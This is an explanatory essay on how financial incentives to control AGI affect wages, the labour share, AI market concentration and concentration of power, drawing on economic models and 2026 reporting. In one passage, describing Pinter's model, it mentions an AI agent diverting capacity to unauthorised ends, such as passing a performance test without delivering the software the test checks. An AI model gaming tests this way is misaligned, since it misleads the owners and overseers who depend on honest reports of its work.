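# Financial incentives to control AGI and the concentration of power

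## AGI, wages and two meanings of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Nobody has built it yet. Whoever controlled such a system could collect much of the income that employers now pay as wages, and could run a company, a ministry or an army with far fewer willing people. Companies, investors and governments therefore have strong incentives to control AGI, but people who study these incentives disagree about their effects. The incentives may push developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) to make AI safer, because an owner has little use for a system that misbehaves. The same incentives may also concentrate power in fewer hands, and both effects could occur together.

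If AGI is defined by the work it can do, it is a matter of degree. An AI that can do a bookkeeper's job but not a plumber's is partway there, and there may never be a single date on which AGI arrives. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes AGI, which is defined by what a system can do, from "transformative AI", which is defined by its effects. Software well short of AGI could reshape labour markets by automating enough tasks, and a true AGI could change little for years if firms were slow to adopt it. The financial incentives come before either one, because investors put money into what they expect AI to do.

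In late 2026 AI is still short of AGI but improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task at which an AI agent (a model that works through many steps on its own) succeeds half the time. Length is measured in the hours a human expert would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

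Developers also use AI to build AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often agents complete research tasks from its staff without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautions that some of that rise may come from staff choosing different tasks to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). At Anthropic, the model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code as of June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90% as of September, according to Anthropic's securities filing.

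Completing a week of software work is still far from doing a job, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against equating the two. METR's human comparison is a newcomer who lacks an experienced employee's background, and most of its tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have results that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

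### Obedience and ownership

"Controlling AI" can mean that an AI does what its operator wants, or that a particular person, company or state is the operator. How well an AI obeys is a separate matter from who operates it, but progress on obedience makes AI more valuable to own.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), by Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a firm that installs an amount *A* of AI capacity and leaves an AI agent to run it. The agent puts part of that capacity, *a*, into the work the owner wants and diverts the rest, *b*, to something unauthorised, such as passing a performance test without delivering the software the test was meant to check. So *A* = *a* + *b*, and the firm earns nothing from *b*. If prices and wages stay fixed, any improvement in training that moves capacity from *b* to *a* makes the same machines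 worth more to their owner. Pinter uses the model to study a different question, whether market prices restrain the diversion, but this result follows from the set-up.

Machines that reliably obey are useful for gaining power as well as profit. An army of machines that ignored a third of its orders would endanger everyone and be of little use to a would-be dictator. If it carried out every order, it would be very useful to whoever gave them.

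Whom, then, should an AI serve? Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, split the usual notion of "alignment" in two:

- Operator alignment, which they call direct alignment, means that an AI pursues goals consistent with those of the person or body running it, whatever this does to anybody else.
- Social alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account everyone whom the system affects.

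Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference between operator and social alignment with the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network for as long as possible. The model works, but it also makes politics much more polarised. Mark finds this out and carries on. Operator alignment has succeeded because he has the AI he wanted, but social alignment has failed. In a variant, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and Korinek and Balwit class the case as a failure of operator alignment because he gave the model too narrow a goal. The software and the harm are the same in both versions, and only Mark's wishes differ, which is why it matters so much who the operator is.

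Polarisation here is an externality, a harm or benefit to others that the decision-maker does not take into account. Korinek and Balwit also count lost wages as an externality when AI displaces workers and creates too few new jobs. They do not conclude that society should forbid this, because an AI that produces a lot of value but eliminates some jobs may well be worth having. Social alignment only requires that the losses be weighed against the benefits.

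Because society does not agree on everything, Korinek and Balwit's formal test relies only on preferences that people broadly share. Suppose people broadly agree that option A is better than B and C, but disagree about how B compares with C. A socially aligned AI then never picks B or C when it could have A, and it has no instruction for choosing between B and C. They suggest nearly everyone could agree that nobody should develop a superhuman AI that displaces all human labour without ensuring that people have enough to live on. There is no comparable agreement about who should own such a system. They argue that even a perfectly altruistic owner becomes a dictator if the owner misjudges what society wants or society changes its mind.

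### Wages, rent and leverage

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. In most rich countries it is somewhat more than half. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes buildings, machines, company shares, and now AI models and the chips that run them.

Rent, in the economist's sense, is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. An owner can earn it when the resource is scarce or shielded from competition. In a hypothetical example, an insurer's claims office cuts its annual wage bill from $6 million to $2 million by handing most of the work to AI agents. Supplying the agents costs the developer $1 million a year, including a normal return on what it spent on training. If no rival sells anything as good, the developer can charge close to the $4 million that the insurer saves, and about $3 million of that fee is rent.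 If several rivals sell equally good agents, the fee falls towards $1 million, and the other $3 million goes to the insurer's shareholders, or to its customers as cheaper policies. In either case, the clerks lose $4 million a year unless they find other work that pays as well. How likely they are to find it depends on which model of wages is correct.

The clerks also lose leverage, which is the ability to win concessions by withholding something that others need, such as work, taxes, votes or obedience. While the insurer needed them, it had to keep them reasonably content because they could stop coming in. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs list several things that have historically given ordinary people a stake in the institutions they live under: their labour, their market power, their role in the armed forces, and the need for their cooperation in government.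 They use the term "human redundancy" for what happens if AI undermines each of these.

Leverage matters because it limits power, and "power" also has two meanings. A laboratory that finds a malaria drug with the help of AI has more power to get things done, and nobody else has to give anything up. A police ministry that uses AI to read every citizen's messages gains power over other people, at their expense. Stead and Hobbs adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber that covers both meanings: an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. In practice, the ability to get things done can turn into power over others once they depend on it. For example, a company whose models run a country's banks and hospitals can dictate terms to that country's government.

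Power becomes concentrated when the ability to decide for others shifts to a few people and fewer people can check or remove them. Stead and Hobbs call this "extreme" only when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire the power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A developer that merely becomes very rich may meet the first condition, but not the other two.

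### From wages to power

The argument that connects all this runs in four steps, and people dispute every one of them.

1. AI replaces paid work. Some economists and AI experts warn of mass unemployment, as CNAS reports, while others reply that earlier labour-saving inventions ended up raising the demand for labour. There is a quarrel about speed as well. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks in real work than METR's benchmark suggests, and that the gap is growing. Against that, METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found its models' benchmark scores rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly thanks to AI's help with the research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both findings can be true,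 since a better benchmark score need not carry over to messy work.

2. The owners of AI collect the gain. Which owners is an open question. CNAS divides the industry into chips and data centres, the models themselves, and the products that other firms build on top of them, and finds no settled answer on where the profit will end up. If cheap models turn out to be good enough for most purposes, the developers may earn thin margins while their customers do well.

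3. Owners therefore want AI to be obedient, and want to be the ones who own it. Hardly anyone doubts that operators dislike AI that ignores them. The doubt is about how much they will pay or wait for reliability when some of the harm would land on others. In Pinter's model each investor takes the risk of an economy-wide loss as given, and under some conditions investors as a group then install more AI capacity than is good for people. Models of races between developers raise a related worry about speed. And an owner who wants obedience need not want social alignment at all; Korinek and Balwit think it may be an afterthought.

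4. Owners need other people less, and so have less reason to share income or authority with them. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. Stead and Hobbs make a similar point about rulers, who have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Loyal AI systems could let a ruler do without such people. A sceptic can answer that citizens keep their votes and their legal rights whether or not anybody needs their labour. The disagreement is then over how long votes and rights hold up once the people who enforce them are replaceable too. Mass unemployment is not a precondition for this step: a government could automate its police and its army while most of its citizens still had jobs.

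## What replacing wages is worth

Suppose an employee costs a firm $60,000 a year in pay, benefits and payroll taxes, and an AI system that can do the same work costs $12,000 a year to run. The firm would pay anything up to $60,000 a year for the system, and a seller would accept anything above $12,000. That leaves $48,000 a year to bargain over. At a price of $20,000, the firm keeps $40,000 of it and the seller $8,000. At $50,000, the firm keeps $10,000 and the seller $38,000.

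In practice the sum is often smaller. If checking the AI's work costs $8,000 a year, the most the firm would pay for the AI drops to $52,000. The employee may also prefer a pay cut to losing her job. If she offers to stay for $45,000, the firm has no reason to pay more than that for a replacement, and it can save $15,000 a year without buying any AI.

### The national wage bill

Gross domestic income is the total that workers, businesses, landlords and lenders in a country earn. In the United States it is about $33 trillion a year. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of it in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, which puts the wage bill at about $16.4 trillion.

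Other published figures for the American labour share are higher. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 53.0% for the same quarter. *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53* (Kıvanç, 2026) cites an International Labour Organization (ILO) figure of 55.8% and gives a world average of about 53%. The figures differ because the agencies count different things.

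| Who calculates it | US labour share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 49.6% | Employees' pay in the whole economy. Everything the self-employed earn counts as business income. |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 53.0% | Businesses outside farming, with an estimate of what the self-employed earn by working. |
| ILO | 55.8% | The whole economy, again with an estimate for the self-employed. |

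Housing also lowers the Commerce Department's figure, because gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which generates almost no wages. By the ILO's measure, the American wage bill would be about $18.4 trillion.

If AI could replace every job on the same terms as the $60,000 employee, running it would cost about $3.3 trillion a year and save about $13.1 trillion. UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* reports a more modest estimate by Goldman Sachs analysts Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong. They think AI could affect a quarter of all work hours, and that a 15% gain in productivity could displace 6–7% of jobs while firms adopt AI. If those jobs pay the average wage, their wages total between $1 trillion and $1.15 trillion a year. A developer or an investor can therefore see a very large market without believing in AGI.

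Moving income from wages to capital also moves it to the richest households. Platypus Economics' *The Great Shift From Workers to Owners* cites Treasury estimates that the top 1% of American families receive about a tenth of labour income but over half of capital income. If one percentage point of national income, or $330 billion, moved from wages to capital and were divided according to current ownership, the top 1% would lose about $33 billion in pay and gain more than $165 billion in capital income. The other 99% would lose at least $130 billion in total, unless the change also made the economy bigger.

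### Why sellers cannot collect today's wages

If a developer's AI replaced a million workers paid $60,000 a year, competition between sellers would push its price towards the running cost, here $12,000 per job, as with the insurer's claims office. The developer should therefore expect less than the $60 billion a year that those workers earned. Most of the running cost pays for compute, meaning the chips and electricity that run the model.

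Another problem, which a monopolist would also face, is that labour of any kind becomes less valuable as it becomes more plentiful. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) explains that before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarcer than labour, so wages stayed near subsistence. Then machines and technology multiplied while the number of workers grew slowly. Workers became the scarce input, and average returns to labour rose about twentyfold. With AGI, firms could manufacture more labour in the form of chips and robots, and human labour would lose its special position as the scarce input.

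Economists calculate the size of this effect with a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from its inputs. A common one is

Y = K^a L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machinery, L is labour, and a is the share of income that goes to capital. AI that can do any job simply adds to L. Firms hire until one more worker adds as much output as the worker costs, so the wage is

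w = (1−a)(K/L)^a

The wage depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. If a = 0.35 and AI makes the total supply of labour ten times as large while the stock of buildings and machines stays the same, the wage falls to 10^(−0.35), or about 45%, of its old level. The $60,000 employee then earns about $26,800, which is also the most anybody will pay for an AI that does her job.

In this example, output rises to about 4.5 times its old level. People supply a tenth of the labour and receive 6.5% of national income. AI supplies the rest and earns about four times the original wage bill in total. Today's wage bill is therefore a poor guide to what AI could earn, because each unit of AI labour sells for far less than today's wage, but sellers may sell many more units than there are workers today.

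How much of this is profit depends on the cost of running the AI. If sellers keep adding AI for as long as the price exceeds $12,000, they stop when labour is about a hundred times as plentiful as before. Their revenue is then enormous, but running costs absorb all of it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a similar result for compute: it may earn very high returns, perhaps for a long time, but once there is enough of it, it earns no more than other capital. Because profits are large only while supply is scarce, developers and chip makers have a reason to enter the market early.

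### When wages recover

Nobody expects the stock of buildings and machinery to stand still while AI labour grows tenfold. AI can help to build factories, and it can do research that improves technology. To include technology, multiply the production function by A, a measure of how much an economy gets out of given inputs. The wage is then A(1−a)(K/L)^a. Here is what happens to the $60,000 wage when labour grows tenfold:

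| Capital | Technology | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | $26,800 |
| 3 times | unchanged | $39,400 |
| 10 times | unchanged | $60,000 |
| unchanged | 2.24 times | $60,000 |
| 3 times | 2 times | $78,700 |

So wages recover if capital catches up with labour or if technology makes up the difference. If the supply of labour, counting AI, grows by 50% a year and capital by 10%, technology has to improve by about 11.5% a year to keep wages from falling. American output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, according to The Tribune, and part of that growth came from extra capital rather than better technology. AI would have to speed up research a great deal for wages to hold, and some people in the field expect it to.

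Land, minerals and energy make recovery harder because their supply is fixed or slow to grow. Suppose land earns a tenth of national income. If labour and capital both grow tenfold while land stays fixed, the wage falls by about 21%, and technology has to improve by 26% to restore it.

### Tasks AI cannot do

All these figures assume that AI and people are interchangeable. Economists measure how interchangeable they are with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms increase their use of AI relative to human labour when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labour. A high elasticity means that firms readily swap one for the other. When it is below 1, the two are complements, and cheaper AI raises the share of income that goes to people because the supply of human labour limits production.

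Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, show how much depends on this number. If AI permanently remains a complement to human work, its share of income tends to zero as it becomes abundant, and workers receive all the income that does not go to physical capital. If AI can instead replace people in every essential task, the labour share falls steeply and nearly all income eventually goes to compute, robots and other physical capital. They also consider a long middle period in which AI can fully take over only some essential tasks.

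Surveyors' reports illustrate that middle period. Suppose a report takes eight hours of drafting and two hours on site, and AI takes over the drafting. One surveyor can then produce five reports in the time that one used to take. How many surveyors are still needed depends on demand. If reports become cheap enough that customers order five times as many, every surveyor still has a full week's work. If customers order only twice as many, the trade needs 40% of its surveyors.

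Korinek and Suh apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They break work down into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. As computing improves, machines can do more of the tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the main simulations, so a bottleneck in one holds back the rest.

Early on, automation raises wages: it makes the economy more productive, and workers move to the tasks that machines cannot do. Later, too many workers crowd into too few tasks. If Φ is the proportion of tasks that machines can do, labour stays scarce only as long as

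K/L > Φ/(1−Φ)

where a unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as one worker. With four units of capital per worker, labour stays scarce until machines can do 80% of tasks. Beyond that point some people have to compete directly with machines, and competition pulls everybody's wage down to what a machine earns. The drop can be sudden. In an example with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they fall by about 85%. Rising wages at 75% automation would give no warning of this.

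Saving and investment raise the capital stock K, which delays the fall in wages. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation and simulate it in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
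| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the paper's parameter values, the wage after a collapse is about 36% of its starting level, while output growth in the baseline AGI scenario settles at 18% a year. That economy has plenty of money to support people who lose their wages, if its owners share it.

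The results change with the assumptions about scarcity. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and eventually collapse, even under business as usual. But a society can also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, even though machines could do them. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages keep growing after full automation becomes possible. Slowing automation would also benefit workers, but the economy would lose more and more output.

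### Would people be missed?

*We Won't be Missed* (Pascual Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do any valuable work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. It divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and might include producing energy, advancing science and feeding people. "Supplementary" work, such as arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it.

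In this model, AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work, although people may keep doing some of it too. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently because automating it would use compute that is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) summed this up as most jobs not being important enough to bother replacing. But keeping this work would not keep wages growing with the economy, because no worker can earn more than the compute needed to replace them would cost. The labour share of income falls to zero because compute keeps expanding and the number of people does not.

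How soon AI could replace human workers depends partly on computing power. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, a figure from 2023, and that one human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. On those estimates, eight billion brains perform at least 80,000 times as many operations as all those computers. If replacing a person takes as much computation as a brain performs, the world's computing power has to double 16 to 23 times to match humanity's. Better algorithms could reduce that number considerably, since an AI may need far less computation than a brain performs to do a clerk's job.

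Restrepo also proves that workers as a group do not lose. If some of them set up a zone without AI and produced what they did before, they could earn their old wages there, so the wider economy has to pay workers at least as much in total. Individual workers can still lose. If compute is the limiting factor, machines take over slowly and people have time to move to other work. If algorithms are the limiting factor, each breakthrough takes effect at once, and a group of workers can lose a large part of its pay.

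Most of the disagreement between this result and Korinek and Suh's comes from their different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which people had no compute. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already have plenty of machines. In their model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy with no automation, so workers lose only the premium that industrial capital has given them. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if people need other scarce resources, because the zone without AI would have to outbid everybody else for them. He thinks this danger is limited because AI could also expand the supply of land and energy.

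Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that this danger is much more serious. In the short run, it says, AI labour can grow faster than physical capital such as railways and factories. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American rail network would be a huge undertaking. Technology might improve quickly enough to make up for this at first, but it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, land and energy limit production, and each additional AI lowers the value of labour.

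In a farming economy, hunger limited how far wages could fall, because a population that could not feed itself shrank. AI removes that limit, because the cheapest labour would cost only as much as the energy to run a machine, which might be too little to buy a person food. Epoch AI puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are guesses, and the first already allows for some optimism about technology, laws that protect human workers, and customers who prefer to deal with people.

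Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. It implies that people could still find work. But the question here is how much that work would pay, and as Epoch AI points out, comparative advantage doesn't determine that.

I find no flaw in the logic of any of the three models. They differ on empirical questions: how many tasks AI remains unable to do, how fast capital grows, and whether land and energy become scarce before technology can make them go further. A low wage would also be much less frightening for someone whose pension is invested heavily in AI shares than for someone whose only asset is her labour.

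### The labour market in 2025 and 2026

The American labour share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to decline in 2001, Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). It had fallen to 53.8% by the last quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), and to 53.0% by the third quarter of 2026. That is a fast drop for three quarters, though the Bureau often revises its figures.

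Most of the decline in the labour share came before anybody could buy a useful AI model, so AI cannot be the main cause. The economist Brent Neiman blames technology more broadly. He and his colleagues found that the labour share fell most where computing and communications equipment became cheapest, which suggests firms were replacing workers with machines. Many politicians blame monopolies instead. Neiman answers that the share also fell in Germany and Japan, where unions or labour laws were strong, and in China and India, where they were not. He thinks AI is a leading candidate to explain the latest drop, but he offers no direct measurement of its effect.

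In Restrepo's earlier work with the economist Daron Acemoglu, the labour share falls when machines take over tasks and rises when new kinds of work for people appear. On this view, the share has fallen because too little new work has appeared. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute puts more weight on bargaining, and told the Wall Street Journal that workers "just don’t have leverage" to bid up their pay. Part of the fall also comes from accounting, because partners in law firms and hedge funds increasingly take their pay as business profits, and the Commerce Department counts it as profit.

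AI might already be lowering the labour share without replacing any workers. Corporate profits reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. Much of the money spent in the AI boom becomes profit at technology companies, which employ few people. Google's parent Alphabet earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth of the staff. In Paul Krugman's account, data centres are also drawing investment away from housing and factories, which employ far more people per dollar. He expects slower wage growth, or possibly falling real wages, but probably no mass unemployment.

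So far the job figures fit Krugman's forecast better than they fit a wave of replacement. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and pay was rising at 3% a year, below inflation. Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence* quotes Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics, who speculates that companies' use of AI is holding pay down. She bases this on one month's data, which show raises in services diverging from raises in goods industries.

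Hiring was already weak. Employers created 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, UA.News reports. But immigration policy changed over the same period, and the number of foreign-born workers has dropped by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025. A smaller supply of workers would explain slow job growth with low unemployment, but not weak pay, since a shortage of workers normally pushes wages up.

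Layoff figures are a limited guide to how many workers AI has replaced. American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, about as many as the month before, so AI would have to cause a great many layoffs before the total changed noticeably. Amazon and other large firms have cut tens of thousands of jobs, but the Reuters columnist McGeever points out in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?* that it is unclear how much of this has to do with AI. Some companies may credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may stop hiring junior staff because of AI, which layoff figures don't count.

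Replacement would probably appear first among junior workers, because a firm can leave an entry-level position empty without dismissing anybody. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis suggests that AI may already be lowering the labour share, since it can do some tasks that highly paid people used to do. A computer science graduate might still find a job, but at a lower salary than she had hoped for. The unemployment rate would not reflect this change, because she would count as employed.

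*Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), however, cites Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, who argues that recent productivity gains predate AI. If he is right, older technology, market structure and bargaining mostly explain the record low in the labour share, and AI's effect is still to come.

### The case that AI will change work more than replace it

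People have feared mass unemployment from machines for two centuries, and wages have risen a great deal in that time. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and when AI does some of them, a person still does the rest. In the Goldman Sachs estimate, AI affects a quarter of work hours but displaces only 6–7% of jobs, and new jobs also appear. Cheaper services could also raise living standards without higher pay. McGeever cites Tiffany Wilding of the investment firm PIMCO, who says AI could lower prices in healthcare and business services.

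Adoption is slow too. Growiec and colleagues expect AI to replace labour eventually, but they say its economic effects have been disappointing so far outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attribute this to the time firms need to reorganise their work and make the other investments AI requires.

This case is strong while AI still has large gaps, but it weakens as the gaps close. New kinds of jobs protected workers in the past because only people could do them. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job is usually a new combination of old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, combines deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. An AI that can already do each of these can do the new job as soon as someone invents it.

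Sellers also have a reason to aim for replacement where they can. A tool that makes the $60,000 employee 15% more productive is worth at most about $9,000 a year to her employer. A system that does her whole job is worth up to $60,000, at least until competitors and falling wages bring the price down.

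## Who captures the gains and who holds control of the companies

Replacing the $60,000 employee makes a developer rich only if the developer controls something that stays scarce. The model may not stay scarce for long, because it is a file of numbers. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, point out that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competing sellers push its price towards zero. Anyone who wants to make money from it has to limit who can use it, for example through patents, secrecy or a monopoly. Developers do this by keeping their best models on servers they control and charging for access. Chips are physically scarce, since each one has to be made in a factory and can answer only so many queries an hour.

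### Following one saved wage

A chip maker sells chips to a cloud company, which rents computing time to the developer. The developer sells AI to the employer, and the employer sells something to consumers. The table follows one job for one year, using invented figures.

| Who | Receives or saves | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | $7,000 from the cloud company | $3,000 to have the chips manufactured | $4,000 |
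| Cloud company | $12,000 from the developer | $7,000 for chips, $4,000 for power and buildings | $1,000 |
| Developer | $20,000 from the employer | $12,000 for compute | $8,000 |
| Employer | $60,000 in wages | $20,000 for the AI, $30,000 in lower prices | $10,000 |
| Consumers | $30,000 in lower prices | | $30,000 |

Manufacturing, power and buildings use up $7,000. The other $53,000 is the gain, and here consumers get more than half of it.

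Competition changes who gets the $53,000. As with the insurer's claims office, an equally good rival model would shift the developer's $8,000 to the employer. If the employer's rivals buy the same AI, they all cut their prices and the $8,000 goes to consumers. An employer without rivals could keep its prices the same and keep everything it saves.

A chip shortage moves the money in the opposite direction, toward the chip maker. Suppose there are only enough chips to replace half the workers AI could replace. Developers then bid against each other for chips. Since employers will pay up to $60,000 per job, the bidding can continue until the chip maker takes nearly all of the $53,000, leaving developers with little or nothing even if their models are excellent.

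### Chips, clouds and circular deals

The AI industry is most concentrated in hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. A large market share does not guarantee high prices forever. Google already makes its own AI chips, and AMD and Intel are trying to take business from Nvidia.

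Anthropic's accounts show how much money flows to these suppliers. Anthropic spent $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was about $17 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. It has also committed to spending another $895 billion or so, almost all of it on compute. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists the largest recipients as Broadcom (about $161 billion), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX's AI unit (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion).

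In the same quarter, customers wanted more of Anthropic's AI than its computers could supply, so the company bought $5 billion of extra capacity on short notice, at significantly higher prices than in its long-term contracts. Some of what those customers paid for Claude therefore went to whoever had spare chips.

Several suppliers also own shares in the companies they supply. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. CNAS calls such deals circular financing and thinks they may make the industry more concentrated. The deals also give suppliers a hedge, since Nvidia profits from selling chips if those stay scarce and from its shares if models turn out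 to be scarce instead.

Google sells compute to Anthropic, owns shares in it and competes with it through its own Gemini models. LPE Project's *antimonopoly and artificial intelligence* warns that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over those of its competitors. Google would lose a very large customer if it treated Anthropic badly, but that loss would matter less if it could sell the same compute to somebody else.

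### Can a developer's lead last?

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued early on that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. That is a market which one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

AI seems to meet the condition for a natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive, but each query afterwards is cheap, so a second firm that trains its own model has to pay the high training cost again. Narechania and Sitaraman add in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies.

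In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that training costs matter only relative to the size of the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train and around $5 billion to answer users' queries, and brought in more than $10 billion in revenue. On those rough figures, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion and two firms could do it for $7 billion. Duplicating the training wastes money but leaves plenty of room for a second firm to profit.

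Several companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that these models are about six months behind the frontier and cost a fraction as much to train. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million in late 2024. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out its research too, and that anybody can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

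They give two reasons to expect followers to keep up. The cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months. And performance improves slowly as compute increases, so a company that spends far less than the leader can still get fairly close. A developer can therefore charge a monopoly price only for tasks that its model can do and no open-weight model can.

If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, a model six months behind the frontier can finish tasks about a third as long. When the leading model can complete a 40-hour job, the one behind it can complete a job of about 13 hours. Many employers would be happy with that, especially if the model is free, but an employer who wants to replace someone's whole week of work would still pay for the leading model.

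Faster AI research could widen that gap. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a follower six months behind would manage tasks only a tenth as long. But followers can use AI in their research too, and might then catch up in less than six months. Competitors also often train their models on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. The leader can slow them down by restricting distillation, as Anthropic has been trying to do, or prevent it entirely by keeping a model to itself. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security holes. A developer could also withhold a model to stay ahead.

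User data is a weaker source of lasting advantage than it once seemed. Social networks gain value as more people join, and people used to expect the same of AI models because more users would provide more training data. Goldstein and Salib argue that models now improve mostly through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems with checkable answers. The scarce input is then well-designed problems, which engineers can write without any users.

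Customers may also get stuck with a developer because they have learned to adapt its model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a company that adapts a developer's model for its own users. The longer it works with that model, the more cheaply it can adapt it, and what it learns may be useless for a rival's model. An insurer that has spent two years fitting its claims procedures around Claude may therefore pay more for Claude than for an equally good new model. If the company and the developer merge, the company no longer pays the developer a fee, but the merged firm is tied to its own model even when a rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

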